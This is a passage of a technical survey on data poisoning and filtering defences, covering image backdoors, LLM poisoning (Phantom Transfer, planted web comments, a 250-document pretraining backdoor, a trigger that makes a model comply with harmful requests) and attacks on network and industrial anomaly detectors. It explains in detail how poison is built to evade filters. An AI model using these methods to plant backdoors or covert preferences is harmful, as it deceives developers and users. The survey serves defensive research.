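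Early evidence supported the assumption. Spectral signatures removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining, the network's error on images with the trigger was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Qi and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with six published attacks, each using 150 poisoned images. The triggers included a small patch, a faint image blended over the whole picture, and patterns that differ from image to image. The poisoned images formed a visibly separate group in all six cases, and SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of them while deleting 0.2% of the clean images.

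The older filters were less reliable even on these attacks. With the blended trigger, activation clustering found none of the poison at 150 images but 85% of it at 300, which fits the calculation for k-means.

The 2021 survey mentions an early exception, a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 for which the features of poisoned and clean images do not separate well. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes another, in which the poisoned images have the correct label and do not visibly contain the trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the researchers told the spectral filter which class was poisoned and let it flag 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found about half. However, the attack is weak against networks trained from scratch, and succeeded at most 4% of the time in a benchmark on CIFAR-10.

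### Removing the separation

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, deliberately removed the separation. Their adversary trains the model and adds a second objective that rewards the network for giving poisoned and clean images indistinguishable features. This threatens a company that buys a finished model, but not a defender who trains its own model on outside data, because the adversary then cannot change the training objective.

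Qi and colleagues showed that poisoned data alone can remove most of the separation. Their attack has two parts:

- Some of the images that carry the trigger keep their true label. The network can no longer treat the trigger as decisive, because that would make it misclassify these images. To fit all the data, it has to combine the trigger with the content of the picture, so the features of a poisoned image become a mixture of the two.
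- The triggers in the training data are weaker than the one the adversary uses later, and they vary from image to image. The variation scatters the poisoned images so that they do not form a tight group. The stronger trigger makes up for the correctly labelled images, which would otherwise weaken the backdoor.

They built one version of the attack with a blended trigger and one with small patches, and tested both on CIFAR-10 against the three filters and a fourth, SCAn. SCAn checks whether the features of a class look like a mixture of two groups. Without a filter, the blended version succeeded on 76.5% of images with the trigger and the patch version on 97.5%.

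| Filter | Poison removed, six earlier attacks | Poison removed, blended / patch | Attack success after filtering, blended / patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3% / 10.0% | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% / 0% | 78.2% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 6.9% / 0% | 69.0% / 94.8% |

The removal rates count only the 150 mislabelled images. Qi and colleagues leave out the correctly labelled ones because those images cannot plant a backdoor by themselves. The filters had help that a real defender would lack. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE used the true amount of poison to set how many images to delete, and where the training recipe affected a filter's result, the researchers reported the better result. Clean accuracy was 91.5% or 91.6% with either attack, compared with 92.0% without poison,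 so a defender would not have detected the attack from it.

### How far the adaptive attack reaches

Both parts of the attack are necessary. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67% of the blended poison, and retraining cut the attack's success to 9%. Without the weaker and more varied triggers, the attack succeeded only 52% of the time before any filtering.

The adversary also has to choose the right numbers of correctly labelled and mislabelled images. With 200 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found none of the poison, but with 450 the attack's success rate without a filter fell to 56.5%. With only 50 mislabelled images, the blended version succeeded 18% of the time, and with 1,000 the filters began to find the poison again, because a pattern that appears so often leaves a strong signal in the features. An adversary who cannot test the attack on a similar data set may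 choose the wrong numbers.

Results varied with the data and the network. On a set of traffic sign photographs, spectral signatures removed 43% of the blended poison and 74% of the patch poison, but also deleted 18% and 25% of the clean images. SPECTRE removed none of the blended or patch poison and missed three of the four ordinary attacks. It deletes images only from the class that looks most suspicious, so it probably chose the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-16, spectral signatures caught more than half of the poison from both versions.

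The separation was also smaller, but it did not disappear. When Qi and colleagues gave an algorithm the true list of poisoned images, it could still draw a boundary in the features that partly divided the poisoned images from the clean ones, but a defender without that list does not know where to draw it.

Some defences that do not filter data did better. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained model and then trains the model to ignore it. It cut the success rate of the patch version from 97.5% to 2.2%, but the blended version still succeeded 72.4% of the time.

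### Clean-label poison aimed at one image

A backdoor works only if the network learns a trigger, and learning it may leave a trace in the features. A targeted attack on a single image has no trigger, and the one in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) also leaves every label correct.

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient for each batch of images. If an adversary could add a photograph of a particular otter with the label "Labrador", the gradient from that photograph would train the network to classify that otter as a Labrador. The attack instead takes real photographs of Labradors and changes their pixels slightly until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The network then learns the same error from images that look normal and have the right label.

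The attack worked on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. When the adversary altered 0.05% of them, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a network trained from scratch put the target in the adversary's class 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on all other images changed by about 0.1 percentage points.

Geiping and colleagues tested outlier filtering by poisoning 2,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, all in one class of 5,000, and then filtering that class by its learned features.

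| Share of the class deleted | Poisoned images removed by the filter | Poisoned images removed by random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (500 images) | 248 | 200 |
| 20% (1,000 images) | 467 | 400 |

The filter did little better than chance and left more than 1,500 poisoned images even after deleting a fifth of the class. This is a hard test for the filter, though, because poisoned images make up 40% of the class and so are hardly rare.

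*SAGE*, the paper on comparing training data with a few verified examples, reports a fairer test of the same attack, with 500 poisoned images. The test includes Deep k-NN, a filter that deletes an image if its label differs from that of most of its neighbours in the learned features. Deep k-NN found between 19 and 56 of the 500. This is unsurprising, since the poisoned images still show Labradors and their neighbours have the same label.

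### Easy and hard targets

The success rates of targeted attacks are averages over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the gradient attack on 100 test photographs of airplanes, with eight trials for each combination of photograph and wrong class (nine classes per photograph). The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the combinations succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

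They found that the difficulty depends on how reliably a network learns the target without poison. To measure this, they trained 100 clean networks for 40 rounds each and recorded the share of the 4,000 resulting predictions that were correct. Three photographs of cars illustrate the range:

| Share of clean predictions that were correct | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 22% |
| 67.8% | 90% |
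| 2.8% | 99% |

For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 photographs that clean networks learned most reliably, and 94% on the 50 they learned least reliably. The final network's confidence in the correct label did not predict this difference.

Xu and colleagues conclude that average figures overstate the threat, and they recommend judging attacks on the hardest targets. That is a strict test of an attack, but a defender's worst case is the easiest target, because an adversary who can choose among several photographs will pick that one. Some of the easiest targets are images that networks already misclassified without poison. For example, clean networks misclassified the third car almost every time, so the poison only had to steer the error towards a particular class.

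The pattern has limits. For photographs of dogs, the attack succeeded 96% of the time even on the hardest targets when 1% of the data was poisoned. A gap between hard and easy targets appeared only with less poison. At 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 26% of hard targets and 66% of easy ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images for each, the measure did not predict success consistently.

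Targeted poison leaves little trace in the data as a whole, so Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders identify vulnerable inputs in advance and protect them, for instance by inspecting them manually or checking whether several models agree. This doesn't require finding any poison, but the defender has to know which inputs will matter.

### Starting from a few known poisons

Qi and colleagues found a remaining difference in the features, which suggests that a defender who knows some of the poisoned images could find the others. *SAGE* uses this approach. In its standard setting on CIFAR-10, the defender has only 22 verified images: 20 clean ones, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different image collection, supplies the features, so the poison cannot influence them.

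The method estimates the chance that an image is poisoned from its similarity to the verified images:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ).

The sums run over the verified images j. The label gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of images i and j, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender deletes image i if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

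Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.6 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.2 to the other 18 clean images. Then ĝᵢ is 0.93 and the defender deletes the image. If its similarity were 0.6 to the poisons and 0.65 to the clean images of its class, ĝᵢ would be 0.34 and the defender would keep it.

Against three targeted clean-label attacks, including the gradient attack, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted at most 2% of the data. The gradient attack's success rate fell from at least 75% to at most 5%. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% in those tests, but it fell by a similar amount with the other defences, so the way the networks were retrained may be partly responsible.

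The same experiments included four newer clean-label backdoors, each poisoning 1% of the data. Narcissus searches for a trigger that pushes images strongly towards the target class. The three Wicked Oddities attacks use older triggers but select which images to poison.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% |
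| Wicked Oddities, patch | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked Oddities, blended image | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% |
| Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE still work well against one of these attacks but poorly against the other three. Verified examples help, but the attacks still succeed too often for a security system.

The defender also has to find the first two poisoned images. With 500 among 50,000, that takes about 200 random inspections if the inspector recognises every one. But *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that alter an image and leave its label correct. At that detection rate, finding two would take about 1,400 inspections. The researchers expect the verified examples to come from slower forensic work, such as the investigation of an earlier incident.

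They did not test adaptive attacks. They argue that an adversary cannot easily imitate the verified clean images because it does not know which ones the defender will choose. But the adversary could make the poisoned images differ from one another, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. Qi and colleagues varied their triggers for a similar purpose.

### Traces an attack cannot give up

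Each of these filters looks for a property that the adversary may be able to remove. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead ask which properties an attack needs to work. A small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples push it in the same direction, so they must share something that recurs often enough.

Their method applies to models trained on pairs of images and text. Suppose an adversary captions photographs of many different things with the same target phrase. The captions are then similar while the pictures are not. One of the six measurements in TraceGuard captures this:

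S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩.

The sum runs over the k images most similar to image i, and ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩ is the similarity between the captions of images i and j. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about a school bus, the ten nearest photographs will mostly show dogs and have captions about dogs, so S(i) is low. Other measurements count how often a phrase recurs, or test whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. TraceGuard ranks all examples on these measurements, looks for those that rank high on several, and uses the data to set how many to delete. It takes its features from a fixed public model and does not train on the suspect data.

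Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. After retraining, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

Against one attack, ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91% of the poison without reducing the attack's success. When the researchers deleted only the poison that the filter had detected, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they deleted all of the poison, success fell to 1.6%.

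Li and colleagues also let an adversary who knew the whole method redesign three of the attacks. When the adversary changed only the wording, the filter still found all the poison from two of them. Varying both the images and the wording in one of those two cut detection to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success before filtering from 87% to 8%, which supports the researchers' argument. For the third attack, two alternative phrasings cut detection to 13% and raised the attack's success after filtering from 1.6% to 16%. An adversary can therefore give up some of the shared pattern and keep part of the attack's effect.

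The filter also missed the poison from one attack at all four poisoning rates below 5% that the researchers tried. On data with no poison, it deleted 5% to 10% of the data in single-source collections and 20% of the data in a collection that mixed several sources.

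## Experiments on language models: poisoned text that reads as normal

The poison in the Enron and IMDB experiments consisted only of word counts. Language models train on the text itself, so a defender can also check whether a passage reads like something a person would write. Developers already do this, mostly to remove junk. They pretrain a model on a large collection of mostly web text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. Both stages use data from strangers, and both usually include some filtering.

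### Filters for text

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a passage. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score combines these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)),

where L is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Suppose an adversary replaces one token of a 20-token sentence with a nonsense word that has a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises to 17.8, which a filter could notice. In a document of 500 tokens, the same word raises it only to 10.2, so a defender would have to score short stretches of text separately.

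A word-frequency filter counts how often each word occurs in the suspect data and divides that count by the word's count in a reference set. A made-up trigger word may occur 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference set. The filter deletes examples that contain words with a very high ratio.

A quality classifier is a small model trained to separate good text from bad, often by how closely the text resembles Wikipedia or how educational it is. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that these classifiers score whole documents and were not designed to detect attacks.

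Defenders can also convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for outliers among the embeddings as they would among the learned features of images. Finally, they can have a language model read every example and judge whether it is suspicious. Unlike the other filters, the language model can use a written description of the attack.

### Poison that the filters catch

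Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, designed a poisoning method to let the owner of a text collection prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and adds passages to the collection that teach a model to answer the prompt with the response. The secret itself never appears in the data. As in the gradient attack on images, the researchers adjusted the passages until training on them changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. Passages making up less than 0.005% of the tokens were enough to plant a secret in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

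Searching the data for the secret would find nothing. But the planted passages are jumbles of unrelated words, and the researchers had not tried to make them look normal. A quality classifier rated every passage low quality, and the researchers found that a perplexity filter could easily remove them too. They did not measure how much clean text these filters would delete.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested several filters on other researchers' attacks before testing them on their own. In one data set, every poisoned example contains the made-up word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter caught all of them with no false alarms. A judge that was not told about the attack also caught them all but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples.

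Catching subtler attacks required a defender who knew more about them. One data set consists of facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona, and another is built around Israeli dishes. A judge given a description of the attack caught every poisoned example in both sets, while the word-frequency filter caught all of them in the first and none in the second. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in the answers to harmless multiple-choice questions. Given the code book, the judge removed all the encoded examples and kept all the ordinary ones. So when these filters fail on other data, it is probably not because they were built poorly.

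Natural-sounding triggers are harder to catch. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that perplexity caught most inserted trigger words but far fewer texts whose trigger was a writing style, such as that of the Bible. They filtered the inputs to a backdoored model rather than its training data.

### Planted comments in web text

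Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive the filters that developers apply to web pages. They assumed an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites without knowing which pages a developer will collect. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments in the archived copies with poisoned questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

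| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The last three stages together deleted 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with natural comments. The filters are strict about web pages in general and hardly distinguish poison from anything else. They score the whole page, and a comment of about 38 words changes that score very little.

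The 0.13% share is also nearly twice that of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. However, the estimate comes from a single pipeline and may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. A faithful rewrite preserves a comment's meaning, including any claim that one car brand is better than another.

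### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They had a teacher language model generate data unrelated to one of its traits, then trained a student model on that data, and the student acquired the trait. In the best-known example, a teacher that favoured owls generated only strings of numbers, and the student came to favour owls too. The effect almost disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. Researchers therefore suspected that the two must start from the same weights, which would make the effect of little use to an attacker who does not know the victim's model.

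Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to everyday training data. They instructed a teacher model to admire a certain target and had it briefly answer the requests in Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 examples. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it, using about 100 word patterns per target and a language model that scored each answer three times. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be concise. One converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

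The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. The students were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, Gemma-3 from Google, and OLMo-2, an open model. After training, the researchers asked each student to name its favourite leader, country or religion, using 50 different wordings, and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean data almost never did. The poison raised the rate for nearly every combination of target, teacher and student, including when teacher and student came from different model families. One exception was the pro-Stalin data that GPT-4.1 produced as a teacher, which had little effect.

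No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filters flagged 4% to 5%, often because of code formatting, and one of them also flagged 3.6% of clean examples. A judge given no information about the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of the clean ones. Another judge, given the target, the method and the teacher, flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. From the pro-UK data it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids.

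The informed judge's score was low partly because the researchers had already discarded every answer that a similar judge objected to, so nearly all the remaining poison lay inside the filter's feasible set. Koh and colleagues similarly searched for poison only among points that a filter would accept.

Draganov and colleagues measured how each defence affected the attack by training students on the data that remained. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each of eleven treatments, including random deletion as a control.

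| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, ordinary reference set | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, clean answers from the same teacher | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with no information | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
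| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so even if the answers were independent, chance would typically move a figure near 50% by about 7 points. Variation between training runs adds to that, so most of the small differences in the table mean little.

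The text experiments tested an isolation forest and the filters from the image experiments, which were activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. An isolation forest splits the data at random and treats examples that end up alone after few splits as outliers. On average, the attack was about as strong after these four filters as after random deletion, or slightly weaker.

Two treatments did better, cutting the average over the four targets from 60% to about 32%. One was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets, data a defender would not have. The other was paraphrasing, which deletes nothing. Draganov and colleagues call the gains from their strongest defences marginal. That fits the informed judge but understates paraphrasing, which nearly halved the effect on GPT-4.1 mini and reduced it from 57% to 39% on GPT-4.1. The attack still worked far too often for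 a defender to rely on paraphrasing.

### How far the result reaches

Unless the researchers state otherwise, their data sets consisted entirely of poison, as might happen when a company fine-tunes on a data set from a single untrustworthy source. In the earlier experiments, the adversary added only 3% poison. Spectral signatures and similar methods look for a minority that differs from the majority, so they could not work here, where there was no clean majority. Deleting 5% of such a data set leaves only poison, however well the filter ranks the examples. The word-frequency filters and the judges compare each example with outside information, so the lack of a clean majority does not explain their failures.

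In one experiment, researchers mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 poisoned ones meant to create a preference for Catholicism whenever a request mentions Reagan. The backdoor also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse version, with Catholicism as the trigger for a preference for Reagan, worked much less well.

The attack's success is hard to predict in other ways too. When the researchers repeated it for 30 public figures, the models' preference rose for many of them but by very different amounts, and it tended to rise more for figures the models already favoured. All the data consisted of short answers, so the results may not carry over to tasks that need long ones. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

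The researchers have also toned down their conclusion. An earlier version had the subtitle *Data-level Defences are Insufficient Against Data Poisoning*, and its abstract stated that even a defender who knew exactly how the attack worked could not filter out the poison. They later softened the title and now write that data-level defences "cannot be relied upon to prevent sophisticated poisoning attacks", though simple measures may still stop other attacks.

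Nobody has identified what in the answers carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all language models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining, so a slight slant in one model's phrasing can affect another model trained on it. This would explain why the attack works across model families and partly survives paraphrasing. It would also explain why 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, which leave the teacher model more freedom in its phrasing, made Gemma-3 name the target more than half the time, while 5,000 answers to narrower questions did so less than 20% of the time.

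Another result fits less well. The researchers created a preference by directly altering the teacher's internal activations. The teacher's answers then praised the target openly, and the researchers did not filter them, but the students mostly named the target less than 20% of the time. How easily a reader or a judge can spot the poison may therefore be a poor guide to its strength.

### Contributions that leak other people's data

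A poisoning attack can get past a text filter without using an unexplained signal. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies companies that collect fine-tuning examples from the public. The adversary contributes a few examples that pair a topic, such as matrices, with a question about it. These examples make the trained model more likely to reproduce other contributors' questions, which the adversary collects by querying the model. With 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 8.8% of the other contributors' mathematics questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

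To test filters, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. They ran three text anomaly detectors on the requests alone, the responses alone and both together, each set to flag 2% of the data, about the poison's share. They also used a language model as a judge. Five of these ten filters caught no poison.

The best result came from running CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, on the responses alone. It found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 2% for random flagging. Its F1 score, which combines the first two figures, was 0.378 out of a possible 1, while the judge's was 0.024. CVDD may have picked up on responses that contain a question where an answer would normally be.

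Even the best filter would probably not have stopped the attack. Removing 39 of 100 poisoned examples leaves 61, and 50 had been enough to more than triple the leak on the same mathematics data. The poison passed because it consists of ordinary mathematics questions, like the rest of the data. Furukawa and Oprea did not design it to evade these detectors.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

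The experiments on linear classifiers measured poison as a share of the data. For a large language model, even a small share is a lot of text. To poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set, an adversary would have to supply 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack needs that much.

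The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. They used poisoned documents to try to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 such documents in the training data.

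The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

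The experiments did not test any filter, and the pretraining poison is probably easy to catch because its random tokens have a very high perplexity. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but the experiments did not test whether it survives the safety training that normally follows pretraining. The results suggest how many poisoned documents have to get past a filter, but not how likely the documents are to get past it.

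Graf and colleagues estimate that, at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an adversary would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned comments into the training data. But the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments would contain far less poison and may not be enough.

### When the share matters instead

*Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, found that doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference as long as their share stayed at 40%. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

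A LessWrong discussion of *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests why more clean data may weaken a preference that is always active but not a backdoor. The preference competes with the clean data, because every clean answer is an example of how to respond without it. The backdoor has no such competition, because its trigger never occurs in the clean data.

One of the mixing experiments fits this account. The attack worked better when strongly poisoned examples were mixed with weakly poisoned ones than when they were mixed with the same number of clean ones. Draganov and colleagues conclude that even the weak examples carry some poison. A LessWrong commenter attributes the difference to the clean examples counteracting the poison. Both effects could contribute.

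The pretraining results of Graf and colleagues suggest that the trigger may not be essential. Their poison was text without a trigger, for instance a claim that Citroën is better than Renault. They measured how often the trained model favoured the promoted name in comparisons it had not seen. They trained the models on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison in each run can be estimated.

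| Model parameters | Poison as a share of tokens | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects even though their share of the training data differed tenfold. Model size also differs between the rows, so the comparison is only suggestive. The share probably made little difference because ordinary web text seldom compares these two car makers and so contains little to contradict the claim. If so, the share matters when the clean data covers the behaviour the adversary wants to change, and otherwise the amount of poison matters.

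The effect faded after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In the larger model it fell to between 1 and 3 points, depending on the amount of poison.

### Deleting a fixed percentage

Suppose a filter deletes the highest-scoring 5% of the data. Whether a backdoor like that of Souly and colleagues still works depends on how many poisoned documents remain. A filter that cannot detect the poison removes about 5% of it and leaves 237 of 250 documents. A filter that catches 90% leaves 25, which should be too few for the backdoor to work. But the adversary can plant 2,500 documents to get 250 through, and even 2,500 would make up less than 0.002% of the largest training set.

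Deleting the most unusual 5% of 260 billion tokens removes 13 billion, about 31,000 times the length of 250 poisoned documents. The filter would remove all the poison if it ranked anywhere in that 5%. Raising the percentage to 10% helps only if the poison ranks between the 5% and 10% thresholds, and natural-sounding poison may rank far lower.

The calculation is different for an attack that depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned. A filter that flags poisoned and clean examples equally often leaves the share at 40%, however much it deletes. Even a filter that deletes only poisoned examples leaves 3,500 among 9,500, or 37%, if it deletes 5% of the data. To reduce the share to 10%, it would have to delete 3,333 examples, a third of the data.

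The defender could reach the same 10% without finding any poison by adding 30,000 clean examples from a trusted source. This works only when the clean data competes with the poison, so it would have done little against the fine-tuning backdoor, which still worked with 100,000 clean examples.

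## Tests in industrial, medical and defence applications

Many safety systems include an anomaly detector similar to the network sensors that Cretu and colleagues studied. Operators retrain the detector on recent records because normal operation changes, so an adversary who can influence those records may be able to make it accept an attack.

### Slow contamination of a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a monitor meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. They used records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes, where the monitor reads the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes. The monitor works like the subspace filter and treats the four main directions of variation in the previous week's readings as normal.

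The adversary controls one node and plans to send a flood along a particular route. During the training week, it sends extra, meaningless traffic, called chaff, along that route. If the chaff varies enough, the monitor treats variation along the route as normal, so the flood looks normal too.

| Poisoning | Extra traffic on the route | Floods the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4% |
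| One week, adversary sees the traffic on its own link | 4% | 8% |
| One week, adversary sees the traffic on its own link | 10% | 24% |
| One week, adversary knows all present and future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| Three weeks, growing steadily | 5% more each week | 50% |

The fourth row comes from a longer study, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). No real adversary would know all future traffic, but the researchers included that case to find the limits of the attack.

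The last row is the most troubling for defenders. The operator leaves anything the monitor flagged out of the next week's training data, so the monitor also filters outliers from its own training data. This may keep out a sudden burst of chaff, but a gradual increase, which Rubinstein and colleagues call the boiling frog attack, can get through. Suppose a simpler monitor accepts anything up to 10% above the highest level it accepted the week before, and that level is 100. It would reject a jump to 130. But if an adversary sends 109 in the first week, 118 in the second and 129 in the third, the monitor accepts each one, and in the fourth week it would accept 130.

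The slow attack was tested on simulated traffic whose pattern stayed the same from week to week. Traffic in the six months of real Abilene data changed so much that the monitor did not work consistently even without poisoning. This limits how far the 50% figure applies to a real network, but it doesn't help the defender much, since a monitor that cannot tell natural change from poisoning is already unreliable.

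The 2009 paper also proposes a defence, which looks for directions with a large median deviation instead of a large variance. For nine readings of −4, −3 and so on up to 4, the standard deviation is 2.7 and the median distance from the median is 2. One extra reading of 40 raises the standard deviation to 12.9 but the median distance only to 2.5. In the experiments, poisoning had little effect on the median-based monitor, which did about as well as the original when nobody attacked. However, the researchers optimised their strongest chaff against the original monitor, and an adversary who optimised against the median-based one might do better.

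### Detectors for industrial plants

Detectors in factories and utilities face the same problem. They often compare sensor readings with the predictions of a neural network that operators retrain as the plant runs. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), by Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai, was the first study of poisoning against such detectors when they use autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. It concluded that these detectors seemed more robust to poisoning than models for malware or images.

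Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), by Kravchik, Battista Biggio and Shabtai, showed that poisoning could work against neural detectors of this kind. The adversary fakes the signals of a compromised sensor while the detector retrains, so that the detector misses a later attack. The earlier result therefore applies more to particular attacks and detectors than to industrial systems in general.

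*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, August 2026) covers detectors that engineers train once on archived records. It uses data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. After cleaning, the dataset has 449,919 records of 44 measurements, and 12% of the records come from periods when the plant was under attack. The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal records only, then added attack records to the training data as if they were normal. A missing label or a careless merge of two archives can have the same effect, without anyone breaking into the plant.

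They added between 1% and 10% poison and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. Seven of the detectors show the pattern:

| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 with poison | Attacks missed, clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local density | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
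| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Main directions, as in the subspace filter | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

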